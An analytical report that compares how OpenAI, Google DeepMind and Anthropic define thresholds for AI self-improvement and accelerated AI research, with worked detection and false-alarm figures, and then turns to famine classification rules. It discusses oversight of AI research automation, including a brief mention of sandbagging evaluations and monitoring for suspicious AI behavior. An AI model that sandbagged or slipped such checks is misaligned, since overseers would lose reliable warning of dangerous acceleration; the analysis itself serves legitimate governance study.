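A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement on a single comparison, if its impact is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, which for self-improvement means stronger security against theft of the model.

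OpenAI describes Critical as recursive self-improvement, or fully automated AI research, and defines it by two alternatives:

- A leading signal: the model is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- A lagging signal: the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3 (two of OpenAI's reasoning models), in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, and the pace has to hold "sustainably for several months".

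At the Critical threshold, OpenAI needs safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. It must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

Either alternative is enough to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, so a superhuman research scientist would put a model there even if progress hadn't sped up at all. But the lagging indicator requires four conditions to hold together: the improvement is a full generation, it takes a fifth of the time, the model caused it, and the pace lasts for months. Someone who wanted to avoid the halt could argue for a fifth condition, that people no longer direct the research, because research they still direct isn't "fully automated".

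The duration condition is meant to prevent a false alarm from one lucky model, which could look like a generation of progress in four weeks. Requiring three monthly readings in a row works like the earlier all-of rule, which had very few false alarms but missed a real acceleration in nearly half of reviews.

Waiting also makes the warning late. In three months at five times the 2024 pace, the company would make fifteen months' worth of progress. If each generation takes four weeks, it would build about three generations before this branch of the threshold was met.

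The leading branch avoids this delay but is much vaguer. A model might be superhuman at writing code but poor at choosing research problems. If it has to be superhuman at everything, this branch is also an all-of rule. The critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that models already have narrow superhuman abilities, so OpenAI needs to say how a superhuman research scientist would differ. It also objects that OpenAI doesn't define the safeguards that would end a halt. Both gaps are odd because OpenAI lists "measurable" among the five criteria a risk must meet before the company tracks it this way.

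The gap between High and Critical is also wide. Suppose again that progress grows with the square root of labor. Giving every researcher an equally productive assistant doubles labor, which makes progress about 1.4 times as fast. A fivefold speedup takes 25 times the labor. METR's estimate for Anthropic, about twice the historical rate, would fall between the two levels, as would a threefold or fourfold speedup.

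### Google DeepMind's two levels and their alerts

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats capability and speedup as two separate thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. The version published on April 17, 2026, numbered 3.1, is the latest of the four that Google DeepMind lists. The two levels for machine-learning research are:

- Automation: the model "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.
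- Acceleration: the company has used the model to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates".

Automation is the leading signal, since the model only has to be able to do the work. It still requires both full automation and comparable cost. A model that could replace a whole team at ten times the team's cost wouldn't reach the level. The cost condition could matter a lot, because some OpenAI researchers' agents reportedly cost as much as $23,000 a day, or $5.75 million over 250 working days.

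"Any team" is ambiguous too. It probably means whichever team you choose, so the model would have to be able to replace all of them. If it means at least one team, models could be much closer to reaching the level, because some teams' work is far easier to automate than others'.

Acceleration, the lagging signal, also has several conditions. Google must have used the model in AI development, progress must have sped up substantially, and the model's use must have caused the speedup. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind doesn't require the speedup to last for months. It also gives no number for "substantially", so the level could be reached at a much smaller speedup than OpenAI requires, or at a larger one, depending on who decides.

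Reaching either level has much the same consequence for deployment. Google DeepMind must write a safety case, an argument that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level, before it releases the model and before "high-risk" internal use, which includes automating machine-learning research. The two levels therefore form an any-of rule for this requirement.

Google DeepMind recommends security level 3 for its acceleration threshold and the stricter level 4 for its automation threshold. The levels come from a scale by RAND, a research organization, that rates how well a company protects its models from theft. Neither level is a firm requirement, because Google DeepMind can decide that its existing security is adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Google DeepMind also says that the whole industry would have to adopt level 4.

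Google DeepMind can keep developing a model after it crosses a level. This is the biggest difference from OpenAI's Critical level, and it makes a false alarm much less disruptive, so Google DeepMind can act on weaker evidence.

Each critical level has an alert threshold below it, meant to warn that a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. The company can use test results, expert judgment and other information to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, but the framework gives no values for it and no rule for combining the evidence. After an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If it decides that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the response may be just to move the alert threshold. That is a reasonable way to handle a false alarm, but it also lets the company change a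 threshold that its own model has just crossed.

Google DeepMind does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. This timing is awkward for self-acceleration, which would start with models used inside the company. The framework partly allows for this, since the company can test more often when progress is fast and can use evidence about its own research speed as well as test scores. Its reason for considering its own research speed is that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into machine-learning research than Google does.

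### Two invented histories

Two made-up histories show how much the frameworks' results can differ for the same events. For simplicity, the company in both histories always recognizes when a condition holds, and "several months" means three.

In the first history, a model is better than the company's best researchers at every part of their job from January onward. Running it costs four times as much as the team it could replace, until cheaper chips make the two costs equal in September. Computing power for experiments is so scarce that the overall pace of progress doesn't change.

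In the second, no model can do a researcher's whole job, but the company has a dozen weaker tools that write code, prepare data, schedule experiments and so on. Together, the tools raise progress to twice its old pace at the start of March, three times at the start of June and five times at the start of December.

| Level | Superhuman model, no speedup | Many weaker tools, large speedup |
|---|---|---|
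| OpenAI, Critical | January, through the leading branch | The following March at the earliest, through the lagging branch |
| Google DeepMind, automation | September, when costs match | Never |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Never | March, if a doubling is "substantial" |

The first history is the stronger argument for having a leading branch. A rule that measured only speedup would never fire in that history, and if the company then bought enough chips to run all the experiments it wanted, progress could take off with no precautions in place. When OpenAI halts in January, it has a system that could accelerate research as soon as the chip shortage ends, though someone could fairly call the halt a false alarm because nothing has accelerated.

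In the second history, the company could reach Google DeepMind's acceleration level a year before OpenAI's Critical level. During that year it makes 39 months' worth of progress at the old pace: 6 months' worth from March to May, 18 from June to November, and 15 from December to February. It would probably reach OpenAI's High level early, because the tools help each researcher at least as much as a good assistant would. High requires stronger security, but OpenAI could continue developing more powerful models throughout.

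OpenAI's lagging branch might not be met even then, because it refers to a model that causes the improvement, and here a dozen tools contribute to it. Google DeepMind's level also refers to a single model, but the company expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows", so it would find it harder to argue that the level hasn't been reached because no single model caused the improvement.

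### What the companies have reported

Google DeepMind's latest assessment found that neither critical capability level (CCL) had been reached. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, lists both automation and acceleration as "CCL not reached". FutureSearch also judged the company to be well short of the alert thresholds and estimated a chance of about 31% that it will report crossing one by the end of 2027.

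Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", which bears on the acceleration level. It also found that some components of machine-learning research were becoming automated but humans remained involved, which bears on the automation level.

On November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the *Financial Times* an interview that is hard to reconcile with the first finding. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and said it had contributed to faster launches. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, and that Kavukcuoglu didn't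 claim the process runs by itself.

If we take the interview at face value, Google appears to meet two of the acceleration level's conditions, since it has used AI to develop AI and this has sped something up. It is less clear whether progress as a whole is "substantially" faster. The four models released in five weeks are variants that trade speed against depth rather than four new generations, and a lab can release variants faster without making discoveries faster.

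Another possibility is that things changed after the October assessment. The company also has reason to sound impressive in an interview and to be cautious in a document that could oblige it to write a safety case. A published estimate of the pace of progress that excludes the effects of extra chips and staff would help settle the matter.

Radar Digital's interview coverage, *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), reports that agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. This could be important evidence that AI is doing research, but neither company's framework includes it, so it wouldn't cross a threshold at either company on its own.

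One concern with both companies is who checks the evidence. The critique of OpenAI's red line notes that the system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's safety tests, names outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), but none for self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Argon report similarly has sections on independent outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but none within its assessment of machine-learning research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, also criticizes the company's reliance on internal judgment.

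OpenAI's announcement of an "automated research intern" in September shows how much judgment it can take to decide whether a threshold has been crossed. An intern isn't a mid-career engineer, and a large amount of agent labor may have little impact, even though OpenAI's figures already put agent labor at 3.1 times human labor, which sounds close to giving every researcher an assistant. FutureSearch also found it hard to judge whether the announcement met its own, different definition of a research intern. It put the chance at 43%, largely because its definition requires the system to be "autonomous".

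The evidence on OpenAI's leading branch is clearer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. A superhuman research scientist should at least be able to match a recent paper, though this test covers only one invention, and AI has made remarkable discoveries in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

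How certain a company must be that a threshold has been crossed can matter as much as how the threshold is worded. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity, a separate category under the same framework. That standard is far easier to meet than showing that a model has those capabilities. If OpenAI applied it to self-improvement, the leading branch of the threshold could count as met well before anyone agreed that a superhuman research scientist existed.

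### Whether one signal should be enough

The main argument for an any-of rule is that the two signals fail for different reasons, so one can catch a dangerous model that the other misses. Capability tests can miss a model because they contain the wrong tasks, or because the speedup comes from many tools and no single model looks impressive. Measurements of speedup can miss one when a chip shortage hides its effect, and they can't give much advance notice even when they work.

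A threshold that either of two signals can cross gives less protection against a missed warning if the same company judges both signals. OpenAI would lose a great deal of money by halting development, so it has a motive to doubt both the capability tests and the speedup figures. Its errors in judging the two would then be correlated, so the second signal would add less protection. Having an outside evaluator judge one of the signals would help more than adding a third signal that the company judges itself.

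The standard objection to any-of rules is that each added condition brings its own false alarms. When the response is as drastic as a halt, drafters who know this are tempted to set every threshold so high that it is almost never crossed.

A second signal can be worth adding even if the company has to raise both thresholds to limit false alarms. Suppose the signals follow the same bell curves as before and the company will tolerate false alarms in 1% of reviews. A single signal set at that level detects 42% of real accelerations. With two independent signals, each must be limited to a false alarm rate of about 0.5%, and each then detects only 33%, but together they detect 55%.

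Drafters weaken the rule if they set the threshold for each signal higher than necessary. With each signal set to a 0.1% false-alarm rate, a rule that fires on either one detects only 31% of real cases, fewer than a single signal set to 1%.

OpenAI's Critical level may be set too high, since "superhuman" and "five times as fast, for several months" are both extreme conditions. A strict standard suits a halt, but OpenAI has no response between extra security at High and a halt at Critical. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are better suited to an early, inexpensive response, such as bringing in outside experts, but the public can't tell how high the company has set them.

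## Anthropic's threshold, which requires both fast progress and AI as its cause

Anthropic's threshold, like Google DeepMind's, can be met through either what models can do or how fast progress is going. Anthropic's speed criterion is much more specific than Google DeepMind's, requiring that progress reach twice its old rate and that AI plausibly be the cause. Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had crossed the threshold, so there is already some record of how the rule works in practice.

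### The rule in version 3.4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. The threshold covers automated research in any field where fast progress could upset international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. It crosses the threshold if it determines that either of these is true:

- Substitution: its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
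- Acceleration: AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because AI is automating the research.

The acceleration route has three conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities to double. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or general gains in productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

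In logical form, the whole threshold is:

substitution OR [(doubling observed OR doubling expected) AND AI plausibly a substantial cause AND further acceleration likely]

The acceleration route therefore requires both fast progress and AI as its cause, but either an observed or an expected doubling meets the speed condition.

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' worth of progress in one year. In its example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, which makes a ninefold improvement. A company at double that rate would fit two ninefold improvements into one year, which makes an 81-fold improvement, not an 18-fold one.

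The pace must also be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The second baseline can raise the required pace considerably. If progress ran at a pace of 1 for years, then at 1.3 for the last three generations before AI began to help significantly, the required pace would be 2.6. A pace of 2.2 would fall short, even though it is more than double the pace of most earlier years.

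Anthropic's rule does well on the two invented histories from the previous section. In the first, a model starts outperforming the best researchers in January, at four times the cost of the team it could replace. Anthropic's limit is five times, so the substitution route fires in January, eight months before Google DeepMind's automation level does. In the second, a dozen weaker tools double the pace of progress in March. If further acceleration looks likely, the acceleration route fires then, or earlier if the company foresees the doubling. Nobody has to show that a single model caused the speedup, because the condition covers automation in general.

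### How the wording changed

A year earlier Anthropic had two separate levels for AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called them AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5:

- AI R&D-4 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. It called for stronger security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their makers didn't intend.
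- AI R&D-5 was the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration. It called for security good enough to stop a state from stealing the model, and probably for a written case too.

Anthropic defined the higher level numerically. It estimated that effective computing power (actual computing power multiplied by gains in efficiency) for the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. Two years of that growth in one year would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. An "observed or projected" increase of that size was enough to reach the level, so Anthropic already accepted either observations or forecasts before the current policy. But the detailed definition did not separately test whether AI caused the increase.

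The 2025 policy also required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding this harder to do. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but said that ruling it out depended on more subjective judgments than it would like.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both levels with a single one. A model would reach that level if Anthropic determined that it could bring about, in one year, two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace.

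Anthropic's main reason for rewriting the policy was that if one careful company paused while its competitors carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. That explains why Anthropic made fewer unconditional promises, but not why it dropped the lower research level just as that level was becoming hard to rule out. Some of the old duty survived, since Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports that cover misalignment. It also wrote in version 3.0 that earlier thresholds with lighter duties might be sensible, and AI R&D-4 had been such a threshold.

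In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that "two years of progress in one" means overall capabilities improving twice as fast. Readers had noticed that the phrase could also mean researchers becoming twice as productive.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows that the difference is large. Computing power for training also contributes to progress, so if it keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply the whole speedup. In Anthropic's example, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold a year instead of threefold, which is three years of progress at the old rate. Cotra allows for algorithmic progress two to three times as fast as before. If that progress grows with the square root of labor, as in the earlier examples, this takes four to nine times the labor. Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps ten times, because faster progress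 uses up the easy ideas sooner. A threshold set at doubled productivity would have been crossed far earlier than the one Anthropic intended.

Version 3.4 also settled that the threshold isn't met when AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose research is getting harder and the pace would fall by half without AI. If AI doubles that reduced pace, progress only stays level. Anthropic excluded this case because a level trend gives no particular reason to expect acceleration later. The policy therefore needs a baseline from actual history as well as an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

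That choice fits Anthropic's aim of detecting the start of dramatic self-improvement. It also means AI could supply half of all progress without triggering the acceleration route. If a chip shortage were holding the pace down, progress could jump as soon as the shortage ended. The substitution route would catch this only if the models could already replace the whole research staff.

The historical baseline is also less fixed than it used to be. It was the average for 2018 to 2024, which can't change much now that those years are over. The new baseline, "the fastest rate without significant AI contributions", depends on when Anthropic judges that AI's contributions became significant. Anthropic admits in the policy's changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

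### The February and August risk reports

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the models.

METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found the survey close to useless as evidence about overall risk. The sample was too small, and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

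METR's objection to the reasoning matters more for the design of a trigger. METR said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators. After Anthropic proposed changes to the report, METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which again found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

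Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was seeing signs of acceleration in AI progress and had an internal model apparently more powerful than its best public one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August came in a public version and a fuller private one, which gave different impressions of the speedup.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of the speedup from AI. In public, Anthropic reported a significant speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested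 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right about that. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than any plausible error in measuring the pace of AI research. Anthropic thought the estimate was on the high side, so suppose there was a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. By the calculation at the start of this report, responding is then worthwhile if a missed warning is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. That is easily true for extra security and outside review. The estimate therefore already justified a modest response, even though "not yet" sounds like a reason to wait.

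METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but called it "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed its "early warning threshold" by then. However, Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it hadn't.

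### How the November statements fit together

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires warning investors about risks. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and amended it twice within about two weeks. Zinner traces how the wording changed, alongside the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

| Date | Document | What Anthropic told readers |
|---|---|---|
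| October 26 | Share prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
| November 2 | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the second amendment covers the company's overall progress. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 didn't seem close to replacing its research staff, so the substitution route had not been triggered. In the second amendment, Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. Under the acceleration route, a company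 can cross the threshold even if none of its models crosses it individually.

The August report is harder to reconcile with the November determination. A doubling counts even if Anthropic only expects it. In August its best estimate was just under 2, and it believed its models were helping to keep progress fast. A company in that position would normally expect to pass 2 fairly soon. Anthropic may have put more weight on its view that the estimate was too high, or its forecasts may have changed during the fall. The second amendment doesn't settle which of these happened. In it, Anthropic added that it was still assessing the data.

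Cotra had concluded on November 6, four days before the determination, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its study of Anthropic, hadn't seen the unredacted version, and was giving a personal opinion. Cotra's argument rests on METR's findings that progress was about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably most of the reason it was still so fast. Those are the two conditions Cotra takes from the policy.

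The policy is slightly stricter than that. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. Twice the average rate for that period could therefore be less than twice the fastest rate Anthropic had sustained. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) used an even looser baseline, comparing the pace with that of a year earlier.

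Cotra's summary also leaves out the condition that further acceleration must seem likely. But Cotra would probably say Anthropic meets this condition, since the same post argues that the speedup could compound very quickly. METR's findings, as Mowshowitz summarizes them, also support this view, because METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

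Anthropic therefore agreed with Cotra that it had crossed the threshold, but it expected the doubling to happen, whereas Cotra thought it already had. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

### What the condition on cause protects against

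The threshold requires that AI plausibly be the cause, which keeps it from being met when a company just buys more chips or hires more people. In Anthropic's example, if computing power grew 27-fold in a year instead of threefold and algorithms improved by their usual threefold, the total would be 81-fold, which is double the normal pace. But AI would not be speeding up its own development, and progress would slow once the company stopped buying chips at that rate.

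A company is unlikely to expand its computing power 27-fold in a year, so more chips alone will rarely double the pace of progress. A mixture of causes is more realistic, as in Anthropic's own case. According to Brinsa, METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and METR judged that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, though it called this estimate subjective and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question.

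If the pace of progress rises from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, AI alone takes the pace only to about 1.8. Anthropic's threshold can still be met, because AI has to be a substantial cause of the doubling, not the only one. That seems right, since a rule that required AI alone to double the pace would need a precise measure of AI's contribution, which even the company's own researchers can't agree on.

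The condition on cause also overlaps with the speed condition. Anthropic already has to compare its pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI. If it triples its staff, that expected pace rises, and so does the pace needed to meet the speed condition. A properly calculated baseline would therefore already account for most of the effect of chips and hiring. The separate condition on cause helps mainly when the baseline is a rough guess, which it probably always will be.

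Hiring can raise the historical baseline too. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that its 2025 speedup had come from causes other than AI. If that faster pace lasted for three generations of models, it would become the new "fastest rate", and progress would have to reach twice that rate to meet the threshold. A company that speeds up for ordinary reasons just before AI starts to help therefore gets a later warning, even though its total pace is higher. That delay makes sense for detecting self-acceleration, but not for warning a government that its safety testing is about to fall behind.

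### How "plausibly" and "expect" change the errors

The policy sets a different standard of proof for each condition. Anthropic has to determine that progress has doubled or will double. AI only has to be a plausible cause, and further acceleration has to seem likely.

The word "plausible" makes the condition on cause much easier to meet than "probable" would. Suppose Anthropic is confident that the pace has doubled but thinks there is only a 25% chance that AI is a substantial cause. Most people would call that plausible, so the condition is met. When the pace has doubled, the threshold is therefore met unless someone can nearly rule out AI as a substantial cause.

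However, the condition on further acceleration may mean that AI has to be more than a plausible cause. This condition follows the one on cause in the same sentence, after "such that", and it isn't clear whether further acceleration also only has to be plausible. If Anthropic has to believe that further acceleration is likely, and its only reason for believing so is that AI is the cause, then AI has to be the likely cause.

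The lower standard of proof also saves time. METR had access to Anthropic's data for about 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and at the end could still offer only a subjective figure for AI's share. Requiring proof of the cause would probably have added at least 11 weeks of delay, which at double the old pace is enough time for 22 weeks' worth of progress. Requiring only that AI be a plausible cause adds very little delay, because Anthropic could have judged that in August.

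The actual delay could still have been long. If Anthropic did cross the threshold by July 15, its determination on November 10 came 118 days late. In that time, it would have made as much progress as it used to make in nearly eight months. Most of the delay would have come from uncertainty about the speed of progress rather than its cause.

Zinner points out that test scores reflect research that is already finished, so they register progress late. Allowing Anthropic to act on an expected doubling is meant to shorten this delay. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators.

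Invented numbers can show what each part of the rule contributes. Suppose that in any one review, test scores show a doubling in 50% of real self-accelerations and 5% of other cases, while forecasts show a doubling in 70% and 15%. Requiring that AI be a plausible cause lets through 95% of the real cases and 60% of the others, while requiring proof that AI is the cause lets through 60% and 10%. Suppose also that all errors are independent and that the condition on further acceleration always holds.

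| Rule | Real accelerations detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Observed doubling only, AI a plausible cause | 48% | 3% |
| Observed or expected doubling, no condition on cause | 85% | 19% |
| Observed or expected doubling, AI a plausible cause | 81% | 12% |
| Observed or expected doubling, AI the proven cause | 51% | 2% |

Adding the forecasts raises detection from 48% to 81% but quadruples the false alarms. The weak condition on cause then removes about two-fifths of the false alarms and lowers detection by only 4 percentage points. Requiring proof of the cause removes nearly all the false alarms but misses half of the real cases. Anthropic's combination works well for an early warning that triggers a mild response, but the stricter version would be easier to defend if the warning triggered a halt to development.

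Real forecasts would add less than this, because they aren't independent of the test scores. A forecaster usually extends the observed trend, so if something has inflated recent scores, the forecast will be too high as well.

The policy also sets no time limit on "expect". On a literal reading, a company meets the speed condition whether it expects a doubling next quarter or in three years. Almost anyone who believes that AI will eventually automate AI research expects a doubling at some point. The condition could therefore hold long before there is anything to respond to, or Anthropic could decline to apply it by saying that the doubling isn't close enough yet. Adding "within the next six months" would fix both problems.

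Outsiders can't check a forecast as easily as a test score, either. Zinner found that Anthropic's filing didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Anthropic also redacted forecasts for future models from METR's study. METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic relied on its forecast to declare the threshold crossed, which is the less convenient answer for a company about to sell shares. Next time it could just as easily use a private forecast to support the opposite answer, and the public would have no way to challenge it.

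### What crossing the threshold obliges Anthropic to do

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to halt development, as OpenAI's Critical level would. Anthropic's policy instead matches its threshold with a list of plans:

- Complete ambitious research projects on protecting models from the best-resourced attackers.
- Keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or AI systems.
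- Assess systematically whether its models are misaligned.
- Become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them.
- Publish its progress on all this in risk reports, with at least one outside reviewer.

Anthropic began some of this work well before November, and had launched the security projects by April. The company also recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry at this threshold, including security that would stop even its own chief executive from misusing a model. But it writes that it cannot commit to following them on its own.

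Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then match those competitors' level of safety before continuing. Neither promise applies if several companies are close in capability and one of them is careless. A delay would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which may also be the most likely one.

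These duties fit poorly with a threshold that Anthropic can cross based on what it expects to happen. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model crosses the threshold. In November Anthropic concluded that the company had crossed it, but that Mythos 5.2 had not. The promises to delay cover models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so they could still apply. But the policy automatically requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a highly capable model, and Anthropic could argue that it doesn't have one yet. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, can still require a review, which may be private. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model is significantly riskier than those it has already analyzed, but the deadline doesn't apply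 to a determination about the general pace of progress. Anthropic disclosed on November 10 that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

On November 30, Anthropic announced a 14-day wait before new models may work on their successors. Version 3.4 contains no such wait, so crossing the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to introduce it. The determination 20 days earlier may have prompted the wait, but the timing alone doesn't show that.

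Such a wait gives the company time to test a model before the model can influence the next one. It also becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up, because 14 days are about 8% of a six-month development cycle but a third of a six-week one. But it would do little to slow an acceleration that was just beginning. In the mathematical model at the start of this report, a wait lengthens the delay before an improvement speeds up research, but leaves the reproduction number unchanged. With the same made-up values as before, 14 extra days reduce the growth of a small gain only from about 6.5% a year to 6.3%.

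## Famine classification, where three measures must all be met

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) uses an all-of rule to classify famines, and there is a public record of what happens when people rely on that rule. The IPC is a partnership of UN agencies, charities and regional bodies that began in Somalia in 2004. It rates areas from Phase 1 (minimal hunger) to Phase 5 (famine), and donors use the ratings to decide where to send aid.

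### The three thresholds

IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021) allows analysts to classify a famine only if an area passes all three of these thresholds:

- Hunger: at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
- Malnutrition: at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, judged by their weight for their height.
- Deaths: at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

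Analysts leave out deaths from violence and other injuries. If the overall death rate is slightly below 2 per 10,000 a day but its margin of error includes 2, they can instead use a rate of 4 per 10,000 a day among children under five. In a population of one million, the overall threshold is 200 deaths a day, or 18,000 in three months.

Every famine classification also goes to the Famine Review Committee, a small group of independent experts. Governments and international agencies usually declare famines, using analysis from the IPC, which doesn't declare them itself (IPC, 2024).

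The manual justifies these special requirements only in general terms, as a way to keep the analysis rigorous and neutral. A more specific reason is that each measure can pass its threshold without a famine. An epidemic can kill 2 in 10,000 people a day even if they have enough to eat, dirty water can leave children malnourished, and families can go very hungry for a few weeks without dying. If all three measures pass their thresholds at once, starvation is by far the most likely explanation.

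### Late and missing measurements

The three measures rise in sequence, as food runs short, then children lose weight, then more people die. A rule that requires all three can't trigger until the last one is met, and the last one measures the deaths that everyone wants to prevent. According to the manual, action after a famine classification is "de facto, a late response".

Measuring deaths adds to the delay, because researchers ask households who has died in roughly the past 90 days and then average over that period. Suppose the death rate climbs steadily from 0.5 to 3 per 10,000 during that time. The average is 1.75, below the threshold of 2, although the true rate crossed the threshold more than a month before the survey ended.

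War can prevent the survey. In the earlier worked example, an all-of rule missed nearly half of real cases even with all three signals available. If nobody can measure one of the signals and the rule has no substitute for it, the rule misses every case. The table compares three ways to handle this, using that example's error rates (80% detection and 10% false alarms for each signal). For the third row, suppose that in 90% of real cases and 40% of others, experts judge that the missing signal has probably passed its threshold.

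| When one of three signals is missing | Real cases detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Never fire | 0% | 0% |
| Require only the other two | 64% | 1% |
| Require the other two, plus the experts' judgment on the third | 58% | 0.4% |

The experts' judgment removes more than half of the false alarms and lowers the detection rate by only 6 percentage points. The IPC uses something close to this third option.

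### What "reasonable evidence" accepts

In April 2019 the IPC introduced a "Famine Likely" class, which WFP's *New guidelines to enhance food insecurity and malnutrition analysis* (2019) presented as a way to strengthen warnings. The IPC renamed it "famine with reasonable evidence" in 2022. The stricter class is called "famine with solid evidence".

The fact sheet defines reasonable evidence as clear evidence that an area has passed two of the three thresholds, plus a reasonable judgment from the broader evidence that it has probably passed the third. All three thresholds still apply, so a good survey showing a death rate well below 2 would rule out a famine.

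The manual, which uses the older name, also accepts weaker kinds of evidence for this class:

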